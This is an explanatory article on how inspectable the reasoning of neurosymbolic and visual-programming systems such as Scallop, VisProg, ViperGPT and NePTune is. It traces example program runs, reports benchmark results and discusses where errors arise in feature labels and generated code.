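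This makes sense, because a program applies its tenth rule as exactly as its first. But longer questions also require the model to read more features from the image. If it reads each feature correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, and an answer depends on six, all six will be right only about 74 percent of the time.

### Tracing the green cylinder

The wrong answer about a green cylinder, mentioned at the start, shows how a user can debug such a system. The question says that a green cylinder is the same size as the yellow metallic cube, and asks what material the cylinder is. A program can answer it in three steps:

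1. Find the yellow metal cube in the list and look up its size.
2. Find the green cylinder of that size.
3. Return the cylinder's material.

The system answered "rubber", but the right answer was "metal". A reader who follows the steps finds that the last one copied "rubber" from the cylinder's entry in the list. If she changes the material there to "metal" and reruns the program, the answer is correct. If Gemini had given her only an answer, she would not know whether it had picked the wrong object, misjudged a size or misread the material.

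However, she knew from the start that the answer was wrong. Stein and colleagues say the cylinder's material is hard to tell from the picture, and they suspect Scallop got it right by memorising quirks of the dataset. A user who didn't know the answer might have compared "rubber" with the picture and accepted it.

### Right answers from wrong features

When Scallop answered correctly and prompted Gemini did not, Scallop had extracted the true features in only 14 percent of cases on CLEVR and in none on CLUTRR, as the previous section noted. In one CLUTRR story, Gemini extracted the right relationships, but the program could not deduce an answer from them. For the same story, Scallop's network wrongly labeled Benjamin as Timothy's son, and the program then reached the right answer.

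The CLEVR example is less serious. Scallop's network misclassified a large blue sphere as small, but the program did not need the sphere to answer the question. Gemini labeled the sphere correctly but got the size of a cube wrong, and the answer depended on that cube. The 14 percent figure therefore includes both false reasons for an answer and false entries that are irrelevant to it, without distinguishing them.

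Gemini got about 24 percent of the questions wrong on each benchmark, so these cases make up at most a quarter of either. Stein and colleagues don't report a matching figure for how often Gemini's own right answers came from wrong features. Their result is evidence against the trained features, but it doesn't show that the prompted ones are accurate.

The better argument for prompting a general model is that more of its mistakes should lead to wrong answers, which testers can notice. Training a model through a program can produce reasoning shortcuts, which the final accuracy can't reveal. For example, the model may learn to report fine teeth on a smooth leaf because that leads the program to the right answer. A general model wouldn't learn to do this, because it isn't trained on the program's answers.

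The earlier image-noise experiment gives some support to this. On handwritten arithmetic, noise lowered the trained system's score by 21 percentage points and the prompted system's by 6, a much clearer difference than on leaves. The trained system still scored about 10 points higher than the prompted one.

### A new program for each question

A fixed program can answer only the questions its author planned for. In *Visual Programming* (2022), Gupta and Kembhavi removed this limit by showing GPT-3 a few examples and having it write a short program for each question. Their system, VisProg, ran the program using existing vision models. *ViperGPT* (2023), by Surís, Menon and Vondrick, gave a code-writing model a list of available functions and let it write ordinary Python.

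The following program, in the style of these systems, answers the question "Are there more than three cubes?" The middle column gives the values from an imagined run.

| Line of code | Value | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| `objects = find(image, "object")` | five boxes | black-box call to an object detector |
| `shapes = [query(o, "What shape is this?") for o in objects]` | cube, cube, sphere, cube, cylinder | black-box call for each box |
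| `cubes = shapes.count("cube")` | 3 | readable computation |
| `return cubes > 3` | no | readable computation |

A reader can confirm the last two lines by counting the word "cube". She can't see how the vision model chose the five words, but she can compare each one with the object in its box. If the "cylinder" is really a cube, she can correct that word, and the answer becomes "yes". If the detector missed a cube, there is no word to correct, so she also has to look for objects without a box.

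Now suppose that someone asks whether a workshop is safe to enter, and the language model writes this program:

`return query(image, "Is this scene dangerous?")`

This is also valid Python and even shorter, but its only intermediate value is the answer itself, which the vision model produces in one step. The reader learns only that the program returned "yes" because the vision model did. The program that counts cubes is easier to inspect because its calls return answers to narrow questions, which she can check by looking at the image, and the code computes the final answer from them.

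A language model could, in principle, write the second kind of program. *NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) describes a newer system whose programs can query a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, about single objects, pairs of objects or the whole image. One example query is "Is the photo taken indoors?"

### Programs that calculate with uncertainty

NePTune's programs usually keep the vision-language model's uncertainty instead of forcing each answer to be yes or no. If a and b are the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No", the program receives

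score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

It then uses simple rules to combine these scores. "Brown and a dog" gets the lower of the two scores, "brown or a dog" gets the higher, and a count is the sum of the scores for all the objects.

Computing with scores instead of yes-or-no labels can prevent a single borderline error from ruining an answer, but it makes the trace harder to read. Suppose a scene has three cubes, each with a "cube" score of 0.9, and seven spheres, each with a "cube" score of 0.15. Rounding each score to yes or no labels all ten objects correctly. But adding the scores gives 2.7 + 1.05 = 3.75, which rounds to four cubes. A reader shown only the labels would see three cubes and the answer "four".

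The system makes other steps easier to inspect. It calculates common spatial relations, such as "left of" and "behind", from the positions of the boxes and an estimate of depth. A reader can check how the program compares these positions and depths, although a black-box model still supplies them.

NePTune correctly answered 92.65 percent of the CLEVR questions it was tested on, compared with 90.25 percent for InternVL2.5, the vision-language model it calls, working alone. On counting questions, accuracy rose from 74.60 to 87.10 percent. With Qwen2-VL instead, the program lowered overall accuracy from 93.55 to 82.55 percent. The drop was largest on questions that compare two objects' properties, where accuracy fell from 99.44 to 78.33 percent. Qwen2-VL did poorly when asked only whether two objects were the same size, with an F1 score of 0.604. Splitting a question into smaller ones therefore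 helps only if the model is good at the smaller questions.

### How often the programs are wrong

In early VisProg runs on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, wrong programs were the largest source of error. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 runs for each task and found that wrong programs affected 16 percent of the GQA samples. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) reports a later manual check of 100 VisProg examples from each of three datasets. Very few of the programs were wrong, and most errors came from the vision models.

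Harder questions still expose faults in the code. Kamali and Kordjamshidi ran NePTune on three tasks with both correct programs and programs that a language model had written:

| Task | Correct programs | Generated programs |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object from a description | 99% | 91% |
| Find objects that satisfy several conditions | 65% | 60% |
| Complete a pattern of objects | 99% | 80% |

Using generated code instead of correct programs lowered performance by 5 to 19 percentage points. On the second task, a larger loss remained even with correct programs, so it must have come from the vision models or from how the program combined their scores.

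A program can also run without an error and still be wrong. On human-written questions about CLEVR scenes, 95.42 percent of ViperGPT's programs ran, but the system answered only 31.05 percent of the questions correctly. Kamali and Kordjamshidi found that NePTune's programs rarely crashed and that their main remaining problem was faulty logic.

One of their examples, about an adult giraffe licking a baby giraffe, contains two errors. The program crashes because it treats "is a baby giraffe" as a relation between two objects. It also includes a query about the object in the green box, although the system marks a single object with a red box. If someone fixed only the first error, the program would send the vision-language model a query about a green box that wasn't in the picture, and the model would still return a score. A careful reader could spot the second error in the code, but not from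 the answer alone.

Automatic checks can find some of these errors. *PropTest* (2024) describes a system that writes tests for properties the answer should have and runs them with the program. The tests raised accuracy slightly, for example by 0.8 points on one set of questions. *VDebugger* (2024) presents a model that uses a record of the program's execution to locate and repair errors. Its developers trained it on correct programs into which they had inserted mistakes. The model improved results on six datasets, but it doesn't receive the image, so it can't directly check whether an object labelled "squirrel" is a squirrel.

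### Whether the trace locates the error

Wrong outputs from pretrained models are often easy to find in a program's trace. In an example from *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement* (2024), the detector should return an empty list if a picture contains no squirrel, but it returns a box around a dog. Anyone who looks at the boxed region can see the mistake, and the program's logic needs no change.

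In an example from *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, the question is whether a picture contains a plastic laptop or a plastic chair. The program finds both objects and sends a separate question about each to a vision model. For "Is the laptop made of plastic?", the model gives "no" a probability of 0.69 and "yes" 0.30. The program uses "no", so its final answer is wrong. The trace shows which call caused the error and how uncertain the model was, but not why the model gave "no" the higher probability.

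A trace can also help users who don't write code. Gupta and Kembhavi describe people who read VisProg's intermediate results and then reworded their instructions, for example by using a better search term for an object or limiting the search to one category. For developers, *ViperGPT* describes an automatic way to find which component caused an error.

Some failures have no single wrong step. For example, one request was to find "the longer row of meatballs". A detector can find every meatball, but the program also needs a rule for which ones form a row, and language models struggle to write that rule. The trace might then contain correct boxes followed by a plausible calculation that doesn't match what the user meant by a row.

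Most of this evidence comes from researchers who already knew the right answers. In everyday use, someone has to decide which answers to check. The code may also differ for each question, so checking an answer can mean reading a new program, whereas the owner of the leaf classifier can learn its fifteen rules once.

### When the program does not decide

Some systems let another model produce the final answer, so the trace may not explain it. *PropTest* discusses a fall-back model that answers when the generated code fails. The user then gets an answer from an end-to-end network, possibly alongside a program that never finished. This could affect many answers, since only 48.67 percent of ViperGPT's programs ran in a test on finding objects in photographs.

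In *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers* (2024), better prompts and an adjustable detection threshold reduced such failures from 12.8 to 4.8 percent of ViperGPT-style programs on a similar task.

With NePTune's optional final check, the program's trace may not explain the final answer even when the code works. The vision-language model answers the question directly, then chooses between its answer and the program's. With InternVL2.5, this increased accuracy at finding objects in photographs from 71.57 to 78.08 percent, and 77.86 percent of the final answers came from the program. With another model, Ovis1.6, only 29.73 percent did. The check is worth using if accuracy is the priority, but the screen should then show whether the program's answer was used, so that users don't study the trace of a rejected answer.

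The word "program" can mislead, because it sometimes refers to text rather than code. In *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues*, Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026) turn the output of vision tools into structured text, which they call a Perception Program. For depth, this text divides the picture into a grid, gives the range of distances in each cell and lists which cells are in front of their neighbours. With it, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy at ordering points by depth rose from 52.42 to 81.45 percent.

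The text is a readable list of features, but it contains no instructions for computing an answer. GPT-5 Mini makes the decision, and it also receives the original images. A reader can check the listed depths but can't tell whether the answer depended on them, so the system fails both the test of sufficiency and the test of a readable decision stage.

### A tree whose branches are prompts

*Large Language Models Are Interpretable Learners* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduces the LLM-Symbolic Program, a decision tree with language-model calls at its branches. At each branch, the model receives the input with a written instruction, and its reply determines which branch comes next.

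Another language model writes the instructions. It takes labelled examples and summarises the differences between the classes as a rule. The algorithm then groups the examples by the answers this rule produces, finds the group with the most errors and writes another rule for that group. Most of the resulting trees reach an answer within three steps.

One tree sorts artificial items with three properties into classes with invented names. Take an item with the values A1, B2 and C1, whose correct class is "sin":

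1. The first instruction has rules for three classes and assigns everything else to "foo". No rule matches, so the item goes to the "foo" branch.
2. The instruction there assigns items with A1 and C1 to "sin", so the item moves to the "sin" branch.
3. The last instruction confirms "sin" for items with B2 and C1.

Anyone can replay this path by hand, because the properties are already words. With photographs, the path is just as readable, but the model's replies are harder to check. Suppose the instruction is "Choose class 1 if the creature has a flame-shaped tail," and the model chooses class 1. The trace shows that choice, but not whether the model based it on the tail. The program can't show this either, because each call receives the whole picture, so the model may have used the creature's colour instead.

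Wang and colleagues argue that these programs fully reveal how they reach a decision. They do reveal the order of the branches, but a model may not follow the instruction it is given. Short instructions probably make this less likely. The researchers observed that language models make more things up when an instruction contains many conditions, and each call in the tree has only a few.

They also tested the rules on people, using screenshots of creatures from the video game *Palworld*. The trees classified 95.67 percent of the pictures correctly, and people following the same written rules classified 90.36 percent correctly. With ProtoTree, an older method whose branches compare the picture with example image patches, the model classified 84.33 percent correctly and people classified 72.74 percent correctly.

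This is good evidence that people can use the rules, but weaker evidence that the model follows them, because the researchers compared people's answers and the model's answers with the correct class, not with each other. If people and the model saw the same pictures, they must have agreed on at least 86 percent of them, but possibly for different reasons. People's accuracy was also only 70 percent on one of the seven sets of creatures.

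### How reliable the feature labels are

All these designs depend on a general model's ability to recognise simple features. Kamali and Kordjamshidi tested this with yes-or-no questions about single objects and pairs of objects. InternVL2.5 had an F1 score of 0.945 on CLEVR scenes and 0.904 on real photographs. Some everyday relations were much harder, such as "in" (a cup in a sink), where the three models they tested scored between 0.42 and 0.50.

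Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared labels from three pretrained models with existing human or computer-generated labels. Precision is the share of reported features that are really there, and recall is the share of features really there that the model reports. The table gives precision first and recall second:

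| Labelling model | Computer-drawn shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The worst results are for colours and simple shapes, which look like the easiest features. The researchers suspect that the pictures were too unlike the models' training data. The good results for birds call for caution because the usual bird labels describe whole classes rather than individual images.

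These labelling models are also small and old. The researchers did not test larger ones because of their cost, and current general models would probably do better. Still, the results show that a model's reputation on one kind of picture does not predict how well it will label another.

Models sometimes answered accurately despite poor labels. A later paper, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), tested three concept bottleneck models that get their features from such labelling models. When predicting gender from celebrity faces, all three had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 for the answer but only 0.54 to 0.58 for the features.

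This limits the argument that nothing pushes prompted features to fit the final answer. The labelling models weren't trained on the final answers, but the linear layers that used their output were. Unlike a fixed rule such as "count the cubes", a trained decision stage can learn to exploit leakage in the scores.

Fine-tuning the pretrained model can bring back the faults of ordinary training, as Stein and colleagues recognise, though they expect a capable starting model to reduce them. Kamali and Kordjamshidi trained a small vision-language model through NePTune's programs on 1,000 examples from a video game. Its accuracy at finding objects rose from 34.92 to 69.90 percent, but they don't report whether its answers to the individual questions also became more accurate.

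A small number of human labels can repair much of the damage. In Debole and colleagues' method, a pretrained model places similar images close together, and a statistical model spreads each human label to nearby images. It also estimates its own uncertainty, so people can label the most doubtful features first. These are the F1 scores for the features:

| Images | Three systems without human labels | With about 340 labelled images |
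|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn shapes | 0.54–0.57 | 0.89–0.91 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.54–0.58 | 0.65–0.69 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.66–0.67 |
| Birds | 0.48–0.79 | 0.82–0.89 |

On skin lesions, an ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.65 with labels for all of its roughly 7,000 training images. The new method scored 0.67 with a twentieth of the labels, but that score is still low for medical use.

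### Choosing the features and the program

Prompting removes the need to train a perception stage, but someone still has to choose the features to ask for and the program that uses them. Stein and colleagues regard this choice as the main unsolved problem. In the story about Benjamin and Timothy, Gemini found the right relationships, but the system failed because its author had not given it enough rules. Letting a language model write the program doesn't always help. In one of Stein and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT wrote incorrect code for a CLEVR question, and they warn that such systems can do worse than prompting alone.

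*Pix2Code* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) takes a few pictures that follow a pattern and a few that don't, extracts the objects, and searches for a short program that separates the two groups, such as one that checks whether all the objects are spheres. On one set of patterns, it classified 90.05 percent of new pictures correctly, compared with 59.69 percent for a neural network. People can read the program and remove or add building blocks if the system has learned the wrong pattern. But the designers chose the properties it could use, such as shape and colour, so it couldn't discover a pattern that depended on anything else.

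In the workshop example, a safety officer could replace "Is this scene dangerous?" with three questions: whether a saw blade is exposed, whether there is liquid on the floor and whether anyone is working without goggles. The program would answer "dangerous" if any reply was "yes". A visitor could then see which hazard caused the warning and look for it in the picture. But if the only hazard was a smouldering cable, the program would report that the workshop was safe, even though every line of its trace was correct.
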